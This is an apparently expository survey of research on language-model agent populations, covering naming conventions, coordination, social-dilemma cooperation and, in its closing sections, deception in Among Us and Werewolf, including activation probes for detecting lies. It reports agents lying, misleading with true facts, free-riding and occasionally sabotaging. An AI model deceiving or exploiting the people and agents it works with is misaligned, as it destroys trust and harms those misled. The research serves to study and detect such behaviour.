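If the letters are equivalent, each should become the convention about equally often. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and the population settled on it. That outcome reflects a preference of the individual model. Flint Ashery and colleagues then limited the choice to Q and M. The models had no significant preference between these two letters on their first move, but one letter still usually became the convention. The researchers call that letter the strong name.

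| Model | First moves choosing the strong name | Runs ending on the strong name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The results for the Llama models are far too lopsided to be due to chance.

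The bias comes from how the model responds to its history. With one game in memory, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated a name that had matched about 99% of the time and switched to its partner's name after a mismatch about 97% of the time. If agents always did this, a Q player and an M player who met would just swap names, and the totals in the population would never change. But the responses are not symmetrical once the memory is longer. After a match on Q and then a mismatch, an agent chose M next with probability 0.936. After a match on M and then a mismatch, it still chose M with probability 0.159. So if two such agents have just met and mismatched, the expected number choosing M next is

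0.936 + 0.159 = 1.095

instead of 1. Small gains like this add up over hundreds of games.

Individual agents are therefore unbiased only when their memory is empty. A single model already has the bias, but it shows only when the prompt contains a history, which interaction between agents supplies. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate whole populations without calling the model again. The results closely matched those of live agents.

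This method made it possible to test eleven pairs of words, four models and much larger groups. Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference and sometimes reversed it. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome also depended on the model. Qwen and Phi populations chose "her" over "his", while GPT-4o and Llama populations chose "his". Small groups could settle on either word, but large enough groups always settled on the same one, except that large Llama populations never settled between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

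### How many agents can overturn a convention

A population that has settled on a name usually keeps it. To test how stable this agreement is, Flint Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always play the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted everyone else.

| Model | Population | Needed against the strong name | Needed against the weak name |
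|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for Llama 3 come from three runs with a shorter memory, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q for M without any committed agents.

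In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored probabilities to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. The most uneven network had 10,000 agents and a few highly connected hubs. On this network, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they occupied the least connected positions.

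Networks also slowed agreement. With four neighbours per agent, populations running on the model QwQ took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully mixed ones, depending on the words. A convention's strength also depends on who meets whom, as well as on the model. In two cases, both with GPT-4o, the network changed which word won. For example, populations of 100,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when fully mixed, but always on "he" when each agent had four neighbours.

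### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg doubted that the agreement was spontaneous. They objected to the trimming rule in the code and also argued that the models might be reproducing published results. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted the convergence. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that nobody can distinguish self-organisation from a model reproducing what its training data contained about such games. They think that only a completely new game would solve this, because the payoffs would reveal the structure of a known game even if the names were disguised.

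In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they thought they were playing a single opponent or a population. The models answered "a single opponent" every time. Their advice to stick with the first successful choice suits two players but would keep a population divided, a point also made in the reply to the trimming objection.

Knowledge of coordination games can explain why agents repeat a successful choice and copy their partner after a failure, but not why they settle on M over Q, why different models favour different words, or why Llama 3.1 abandons an established convention unprompted. The models could not have learned these results from any publication. Biased agreement also appeared when the names were random six-character strings. The agents did not always play the textbook strategy either. The supplement to the original study reports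 that they often treated their partner as an opponent and sometimes gave up points to reduce the partner's score.

The reply's argument from committed minorities is less convincing. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that a model following a known optimal strategy would keep the established name. But a model that has learned from its training data to match its partner would also switch once enough partners play something else. The minority experiments rule out a memorised outcome, but the models may still have memorised a way of playing. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that data leakage is a problem in this kind of research, and that it is hard to test whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows.

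A null model suggests that agreement by itself needs neither knowledge nor incentives. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, represents each agent by the probabilities with which it would use each name. One agent draws a name from its probabilities and sends it, and the listener moves towards what it heard:

new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × message

Here α is how strongly one message affects the listener. Suppose α is 0.2 and everyone is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat". A listener who hears "cat" will then say "cat" with probability 0.6, which makes the next listener slightly more likely to hear it too. Chance differences therefore grow until one name takes over. If agents could send their full probabilities instead of one word, the even split would persist.

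Tanaka also ran GPT-4o agents in a naming game without rewards, and they still agreed on a name. In groups of eight, the winning name varied from run to run, while in groups of 800, a slight preference for "cat" made it win every time. This fits what Flint and colleagues found about group size.

Luck alone probably does not explain the agreement in the original experiment, though. In Tanaka's model without bias, the number of population rounds needed to reach agreement grows in proportion to group size, so 200 agents should take about eight times as long as 24. Flint Ashery and colleagues found similar speeds across group sizes, which suggests that the models' biases or their responses to the payoffs also pushed the populations towards agreement.

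Barrie and Törnberg are therefore right that consensus is poor evidence that language models organise themselves as people do. Flint Ashery and colleagues did not claim that models do, since their study explicitly does not use them as stand-ins for people. Their better-supported finding is that each model has hidden asymmetries, which testing single first moves misses and repeated interaction turns into a group-wide preference. A later section covers how far models recognise other famous experiments.

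### Why identical guesses fail

When a task requires agents to divide the work, it doesn't help for them all to do the same thing. In Riedl's task, each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the only feedback is whether the total of the guesses was too high or too low. The agents do not know how many others there are or what they guessed.

Suppose three agents are looking for a total of 50, and each uses binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range.

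| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 36 | too low |
| 3 | 18 | 54 | too high |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | too low |
| 5 | 16 | 48 | too low |
| 6 | 17 | 51 | too high |

The agents are now stuck. Three equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of three, so the total can only move between 48 and 51. Each agent has learned that 16 is too low and 17 too high, which would be impossible if it were playing alone. If the target were 48, the same agents would succeed in round five, but only because 48 is divisible by three.

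Unequal guesses remove this limit because one agent can make fine adjustments while the others hold still. For example, guesses of 20, 20 and 8 total 48, and the third agent can bring the total to 50 by moving to 10. When ten agents move in step, the smallest possible change in the total is ten, so the problem gets worse as the group grows. In Riedl's preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

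### Measuring whether agents complement each other

Riedl's measures test for synergy, which the first section illustrated with two coins. The standard example is the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

| First input | Second input | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four rows are equally likely, the inputs jointly carry one bit of information about the result, and separately they carry none. For each pair of agents, Riedl splits the information their current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

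total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is what either agent alone would provide. In the XOR example, the redundant information and each agent's unique information are zero, and the synergy is one bit.

Riedl scores the whole group with the measure *S* from the first section, which is the information that the group's total error gives about its own next value, minus the sum of the information that each agent's guess gives about that value. He first sorts each quantity into high and low values. If ten identical agents swing between high and low in step, the current error predicts the next one perfectly, which gives one bit of information. Each agent's guess also gives one bit, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A group that only oscillates therefore scores very low, even though its behaviour is completely predictable.

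Riedl's comparison with shuffled records also helps show where the synergy comes from. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round. This keeps the group's total but removes lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing high and another always low. The other shuffle shifts the agents' records against each other in time, so the agents no longer respond to the same feedback at the same moment. If a score drops after the first shuffle, it depended on lasting roles, and if it drops after the second, it depended on alignment between agents. The appendix describes the time shuffle differently, as reordering short blocks of rounds for all agents together, which breaks the sequence of events but keeps the agents aligned within each block.

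### What Riedl's groups did

In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each also received a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third condition added an instruction to think about what others might guess.

Groups showed signs of synergy in all three conditions, but the evidence is uneven. On the whole-group score, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the 0.05 significance threshold, less than the 5% expected by chance. The result for this score depends on pooling the groups, whose scores were typically slightly higher than those of the shuffled records. On the pairwise measure, 37% of plain groups passed, compared with 44% of groups with personas and 18% of groups told to think about others.

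The result also depends on the correction used. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that only do binary search, only the groups told to think about others showed significant synergy. When he removed a simple time trend instead, all the groups except these showed it.

The conditions differed most clearly in stability. Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. The value was close to zero with the plain prompt and with personas alone, and clearly positive with personas and the instruction together. A third agent added little to what the best pair predicted, so the groups seem to have aligned in pairs rather than formed more complex arrangements. Agents given both personas and the instruction also differed most consistently from one another.

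The agents may not have worked this out for themselves. The added instruction was to consider whether others are guessing higher or lower and to adapt "to complement the group", which comes close to prescribing a division of labour. Conversely, every agent in all three conditions was also prompted to start with binary search, the strategy that makes identical agents oscillate. The experiment shows that a prompt can change how a group coordinates, but it is weak evidence that agents would find roles unaided.

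Better coordination did not clearly improve results, as the overall success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It suggests that the instruction raised the chance of success by about 3.4 percentage points by increasing synergy (*p* = 0.053, with a confidence interval that just includes zero). Synergy alone did not predict success, although groups with both high synergy and high redundancy did better.

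Riedl repeated the experiment with 100 groups per condition on four other models, which had these success rates:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Most groups running on the small 8B model kept alternating between too high and too low. In three of the four models, groups told to think about others did worse than groups given only personas, though differences of a few points could be due to chance.

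Qwen3, a reasoning model, failed differently. Its agents could loop endlessly when feedback seemed contradictory, for instance when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Some realised that other agents might have changed their guesses but could not decide how to respond. Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once, and Qwen3's success rates depend on that help.

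### Division of labour in later experiments

Results from 2026 conflict on whether agents specialise without assigned roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role descriptions from groups solving mathematics problems. Every agent proposed its own final answer in at most 12% of first cycles with roles, compared with at least 84.6% without them. However, in the version without roles, every agent was also prompted to give its current best answer, which probably caused part of the change. The assigned roles produced specialisation but did not improve the group's first answer.

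Agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) chose their own roles but did not settle into fixed positions. Groups of eight used 5,006 different role names across the experiments. By contrast, *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a stable division of labour without central coordination. Its index of how firmly the division had set reached 0.972, even when all agents had the same skills. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a role, since an agent can take a new role name for each task without behaving differently.

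Behaviour is easier to interpret when researchers count what each agent does. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) used rewards to train small language models in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The seven agents had no role labels, but three ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. These roles came from training, whereas Riedl's agents had only their prompts and the history of one game.

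The same study checked whether successful pairs were working as a team by also testing each agent alone. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, two trained agents earned a high reward together, but each could also deliver meals alone. In a layout where neither agent could reach everything, the trained pair made about 7.6 deliveries on average, while each agent alone made none.

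## Do agents cooperate when each would gain by defecting?

In the naming game and in Riedl's guessing task, whatever helped the group also helped each agent. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Language-model agents often cooperate in such games, and there are two common explanations. One is conditional reciprocity, where an agent cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops when they defect. The other is that training has made the model obliging towards everyone, like the overly agreeable residents of Smallville.

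### Repeated games between two players

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play ten-round games against one another and against simple scripted partners. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The prompts labelled the two moves F and J and included the number of rounds.

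GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a copy of itself and with a partner scripted to always cooperate. When another scripted partner defected only in the first round, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger.

| GPT-4's moves in rounds 2 to 10 | GPT-4's score | Partner's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects (what it did) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
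| Always cooperates | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4 profited from never forgiving its scripted partner, but only because the script did not retaliate. It remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the cover story and the length of the game, but it started cooperating again when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. When they told it in advance that the partner would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

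GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, where defecting against a cooperator earns two extra points at no risk. It also did not respond when the chance of another round changed. Its play looks more like a fixed rule of cooperating until the other player defects than a calculation about the future. (A later section covers tournaments that vary the chance of another round.)

In a 2023 preprint by Akata and colleagues, two weaker models, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, cooperated in every round even with a partner that always defected, and scored zero against it. They may have been repeating a letter rather than being extremely agreeable. The cooperative move was labelled J, and in the second game that the researchers studied closely, both models also nearly always chose J, whether or not it gave them the higher score.

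That second game is the battle of the sexes, in which a couple wants to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get nothing. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns.

When GPT-4 played ten rounds with a scripted partner that alternated, it chose its own favourite every time. Their choices matched in only five rounds, and GPT-4 scored 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by alternating throughout. Yet when asked to predict the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 onwards. Akata and colleagues then had it make a prediction before each choice, and it began to alternate from round 5.

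They also tested this change with 195 people, who each played both games against GPT-4. In the battle of the sexes, people matched more often and scored higher against the version that predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not differ significantly. GPT-4 therefore failed partly because it did not use information it could already work out. Later models vary widely in the battle of the sexes. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated games, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

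### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that extends the dilemma to five agents who share a resource. The agents use a version of the generative-agent design, and all five run on the same model. In the fishery scenario, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

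If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents take *x* in total, the stock does not shrink as long as

2 × (*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, which means *x* ≤ *h*/2

With a full lake, the group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, and every agent ends the year with 120 tons.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. To refill the lake, the agents must leave 50 tons in it the next month, so they can take only 30 between them, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 26 tons instead of 20, each of the others gets 16, and the group gets 10 fewer in total. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody gets any more.

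Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of three scenarios: the fishery, sheep on a pasture, and factories polluting a river. The table shows the number of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Runs that survived | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53%) | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 (47%) | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 (40%) | 6.6 |
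| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | none | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the simulation. For example, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study how agents govern themselves.

GovSim measures how well a model understands the situation as well as how willing it is to cooperate, so a collapse does not show that the agents were selfish. An agent that empties the lake in the first month gives up a possible 120 tons for 20, which is a poor choice even for a selfish agent unless it expects the others to empty the lake anyway. Piatti and colleagues also gave the models test problems where they chose a catch without group discussion. No model chose a sustainable amount more than about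 30% of the time, and accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the differences between models in survival time. Agents also did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, although the three scenarios have the same mathematics.

Conversation helped agents cooperate. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models whose agents had survived in more than 10% of runs, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. These agreements were not binding, unlike the contracts covered in a later section.

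In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues tried to get agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called universalization. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month "if everyone takes more than" a certain amount. With this addition, groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units.

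The added sentence gave the agents that month's sustainable limit. They may have done better because they no longer had to calculate it, rather than because they considered everyone's behaviour. Giving some agents only the limit and others only the moral question would separate these explanations.

Piatti and colleagues also tested groups of GPT-4o agents by adding a fifth agent after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain per agent fell from 66 units to about 35. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after the others discussed the problem with it. The groups could therefore sometimes persuade a defector to take less, but not reliably.

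### Paying into a common fund

In a public goods game, agents pay into a shared fund instead of taking from a shared resource. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran one for 15 rounds with seven agents, who could not talk to each other. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so an agent's payoff is

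20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (all contributions) / (number of members)

With seven members, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes, but if all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

Each round, agents also choose between two groups, and in one of them they can spend tokens to reward or punish other members. A token spent on a reward gives the other agent one token, while a token spent on punishment takes away three. An agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens ends up with about 15.4 more tokens. If each of the six other members spends one token on punishing it, it loses 18, which is more than it gained by free-riding. But each member keeps more tokens if it leaves the punishing to the others.

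Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
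| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The conventional models contributed more than the reasoning models, and Llama 3.3 matched the 18.3 tokens people contributed in the original experiment. The paper's claim that reasoning models become free-riders fits the o1 models best. With o3-mini, average contributions rose with more reasoning, although the high reasoning setting had only one run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the result may reflect that company's training at the time as much as reasoning itself.

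The agents also enforced cooperation differently from people. People had punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o did not punish at all. But the groups of conventional models contained no free-riders, so it is unknown how those models would have responded to one.

Shirado and Li (2025) found a similar pattern across six economic games. Reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less, and groups with more of them earned less over repeated rounds.

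### Passing strategies to the next generation

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, asked whether cooperation grows when successful agents pass on their strategies. Twelve agents play the donor game, starting with 10 units each. In every round, the program pairs them at random, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give to the other, who receives twice that amount. The two never meet again, so the recipient cannot return the favour, but later donors will see how generous the donor was. Each donor learns what share of its resources the recipient gave in the previous round, what share that agent's partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

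Each agent writes its strategy in one sentence before the game. After 12 rounds, the six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and write their own modified versions. The process runs for ten generations. All the agents are told that their goal is to maximise their own resources and that the top half will survive.

Average resources would reach 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, because the donations compound, but everyone would finish with 10 if nobody gave anything. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each of three models. Average resources grew over the generations in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fell in all five with GPT-4o, though only slightly in absolute terms. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, they rose in several runs and then fell sharply.

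In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

The strategies also changed. One Claude agent in the first generation began by giving 40%, while one in the tenth began with 62% and had detailed rules for giving less to ungenerous recipients. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation began with 20%, and one in the tenth began with 6%.

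Donations could rise over the generations even without selection, if Claude tends to make strategies slightly kinder when it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility and note that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less so. Researchers could test this by choosing the survivors at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a condition without selection, but in a different game.

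Some evidence suggests that reputation mattered. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one earlier donation instead of three, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. In another version, donors could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average resources rose further, although its agents used this punishment in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat alone may have been enough, or the difference may be due to chance. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with fewer resources.

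### Cooperation when thinking costs energy

In the Energy Society, an agent has to pay for its own reasoning. Hansen and colleagues charge it energy for each call to its model:

cost = 0.015 × tokens generated × √(model size in billions of parameters)

A 1,000-token reply uses 30 units of energy for a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 for a 9-billion-parameter model. Agents earn energy by solving multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same question share the reward. An agent that runs out of energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

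The five agents ran on different small models, three with about 4 billion parameters and two with 8 or 9 billion. Hansen and colleagues ran every version of the simulation with each of two goals in the prompt, to maximise the agent's own energy or to maximise the total energy of all the agents.

In the standard version, agents working for themselves never donated. With the shared goal, four of the five did, and donations made up 29% of one agent's actions. Nearly all the donated energy went to the two larger models, which kept running out. The donations kept those two active for longer, but two of the smaller models now shut down in some runs, and no agent earned as much as it spent. The donations did not serve the group's goal well.

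Hansen and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. When they removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent shut down or donated. When they removed the phase in which agents recommend actions to each other, agents working for the group chose the same question 21.4 times per run instead of 8.6. Agents that could sabotage a question did so only four times across all runs, and all four cases involved the same agent working for itself.

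The donations are weak evidence of spontaneous cooperation because they appeared when the prompt set a collective goal. They do not look like reciprocity either, because the largest model in the standard version received the most donations and made none. So donations depended on whether the recipient had shut down, not whether it had helped others.

### Reciprocity or agreeableness?

The two explanations of cooperation predict different behaviour when a partner defects. Two further tests help show whether an agent that reciprocates is following a habit or responding to the payoffs. These are the last round of a game of known length and the harmony game, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does.

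| Situation | Agreeable to everyone | Copies the partner out of habit | Responds to the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner keeps defecting in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Partner defects in the harmony game | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Known last round with a cooperative partner | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

Most of these studies cannot show whether agents cooperate because they were trained to be agreeable or for some other reason. In GovSim's standard runs and in the public goods game, all members of a group ran on the same model, so an agreeable model mostly met agreeable partners. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recorded the agents' stated reasons and found that cooperative groups appealed to the common good far more often, but a model trained to be helpful would also give such reasons. The donor game comes closer to separating the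 explanations, because cooperation weakened when agents knew less about their partners' past.

Experiments with scripted partners give clearer evidence. Akata and colleagues showed that GPT-4 stopped cooperating after its partner defected once, so it did not cooperate with everyone. It did not react to the last round, which suggests habit rather than calculation.

The most informative test is *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while exploiting it. The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and the facial expressions the model saw after each round.

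The older models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. On average, these models and people from an earlier experiment cooperated 74% of the time with generous partners. The paper gives 33% for extortionate partners, but its other averages imply 27% or less. The partner's strategy affected each of the three models more than it affected people, which agreeableness alone cannot explain. But de Melo and colleagues report that the older models did not handle the harmony game consistently, which suggests that they were partly reacting to familiar social cues rather than to the payoffs.

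The newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated almost uniformly in the harmony game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they based their choices mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation. Some kept cooperating in the last round, while others consistently defected. The newer models therefore come closer to responding to the payoffs, though to varying degrees. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in training data, size and safety training as well as reasoning.

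These results make it hard to claim that reasoning models defect regardless of their partners. They neither confirm nor overturn the finding that reasoning models free-ride, because they come from games against one scripted player rather than a public goods game with six others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes both kinds of game in a comparison of providers and model generations. Its main result is that models differ in how they cooperate even as their competitive play becomes more alike, which is another reason not to treat reasoning models as a single group.

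## Do agents persuade, deceive and conform to one another?

Talking helped the agents in GovSim share a lake, and groups sometimes persuaded a greedy newcomer to take less. But a transcript rarely shows why an agent changed its mind. Suppose agent B answers a question with 37, then switches to 42 after hearing agent A's answer of 42. A may have given B a good reason, or A may have known that 42 was wrong and gained from B's mistake. B may also have switched because A and four others had all said 42.

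These three processes are persuasion by argument, deception and conformity, and each needs its own evidence.

| Process | What changes the listener's answer | What researchers need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by argument | The reasons | The listener's belief before and after, and the same for a listener who hears no argument |
| Deception | A false belief that benefits the speaker | What the speaker privately knew, and what the listener believed before and after |
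| Conformity | The number of others who agree | The listener's answer when alone, and after seeing the others' answers without reasons |

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) also distinguish deception from lying. They define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead and gain an advantage. Steering a discussion towards irrelevant but true facts is therefore deception without lying.

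### A round of Among Us

Most research on deception between agents uses hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us. The program secretly assigns a few players to a hostile minority, which wins by staying hidden while the majority tries to vote it out. (The next section covers Diplomacy, where players can break their promises.)

In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's text version of Among Us, five crewmates have tasks to complete around a map, and two impostors try to kill them. At each step, a player reads its observations and picks an action from a menu. Everyone can move, report a body or call a meeting. Only crewmates can complete tasks, and only impostors can kill, travel through vents or fake a task.

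Suppose Red, an impostor, finds Blue alone in the electrical room, kills Blue and leaves through a vent. Green walks in and reports the body, which starts a meeting with three rounds of discussion and a vote. Red falsely says it was in the medical bay the whole time. It adds that it saw Yellow near the electrical room, which is true but meant to mislead. If the others vote Yellow out, three crewmates are left against two impostors. The crew wins by completing all its tasks or removing both impostors. The impostors win when they outnumber the crew or after 50 steps.

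The program records where everyone was, so researchers can check Red's alibi. Red's role alone does not show whether the alibi is true, because impostors often tell the truth and crewmates can be mistaken. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf dialogue, notes the same limitation in its own data.

### How well agents play the liar

The earliest studies used models from 2023 or before. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, had language models play Werewolf without extra training and reported that strategic behaviour began to emerge. In *Hoodwinked* (2023), Aidan O'Gara found that killers in a text-based game often lied and blamed others, which measurably affected the votes. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), stronger models deceived better in that game mainly because they were more persuasive in discussion, rather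 than because they acted differently.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared 18 models available in April 2025. They ran 2,054 games, filled the seven seats at random from these models, and gave each model one rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Both ratings use the Elo system from chess, where every player starts at 1,500. An impostor with rating *R* that faces crewmates with an average rating of *C* has an expected chance of winning of

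*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*C* − *R*)/400))

After the game, the program updates the rating:

new rating = *R* + 32 × (*S* − *E*)

Here *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,700 against crewmates averaging 1,500 is expected to win with probability 0.76, so it gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher impostor ratings than other models. As crewmates, small and non-reasoning models did about as well as the most advanced ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI has improved deception more than its detection.

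The ratings measure wins, which depend on more than deception. An impostor can win by choosing its victims carefully or by surviving until time runs out. One player also matters less as a crewmate than as an impostor, because an impostor is one of two, while a crewmate is one of five and can be outvoted by four weaker teammates. Crewmate ratings should therefore be closer together than impostor ratings, even if models differed equally in skill at both roles. Testing every model with the same fixed teammates and opponents would remove this problem.

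For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with agents based on Llama 3.2 and used Gemini to classify the dialogue. Of the utterances they counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal statements) and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. No type of deception predicted who won.

These agents had few opportunities to lie, because 98% of utterances were suggestions or instructions, such as proposing to check a room together. The study's deception categories also include none for honest statements, although Milkowski and Weninger applied them to crewmates too, so much of the equivocation may be ordinary vagueness. The results cover one model family, already old by 2026, and newer models may play quite differently.

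### Looking for deception inside the model

An agent's words do not reveal what it knew when it spoke. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso therefore also examined activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns these numbers into a score:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is a list of 5,120 activations from the middle of Microsoft's Phi-4 model, *w* and *b* are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The training examples contrasted honest and dishonest text from outside the game.

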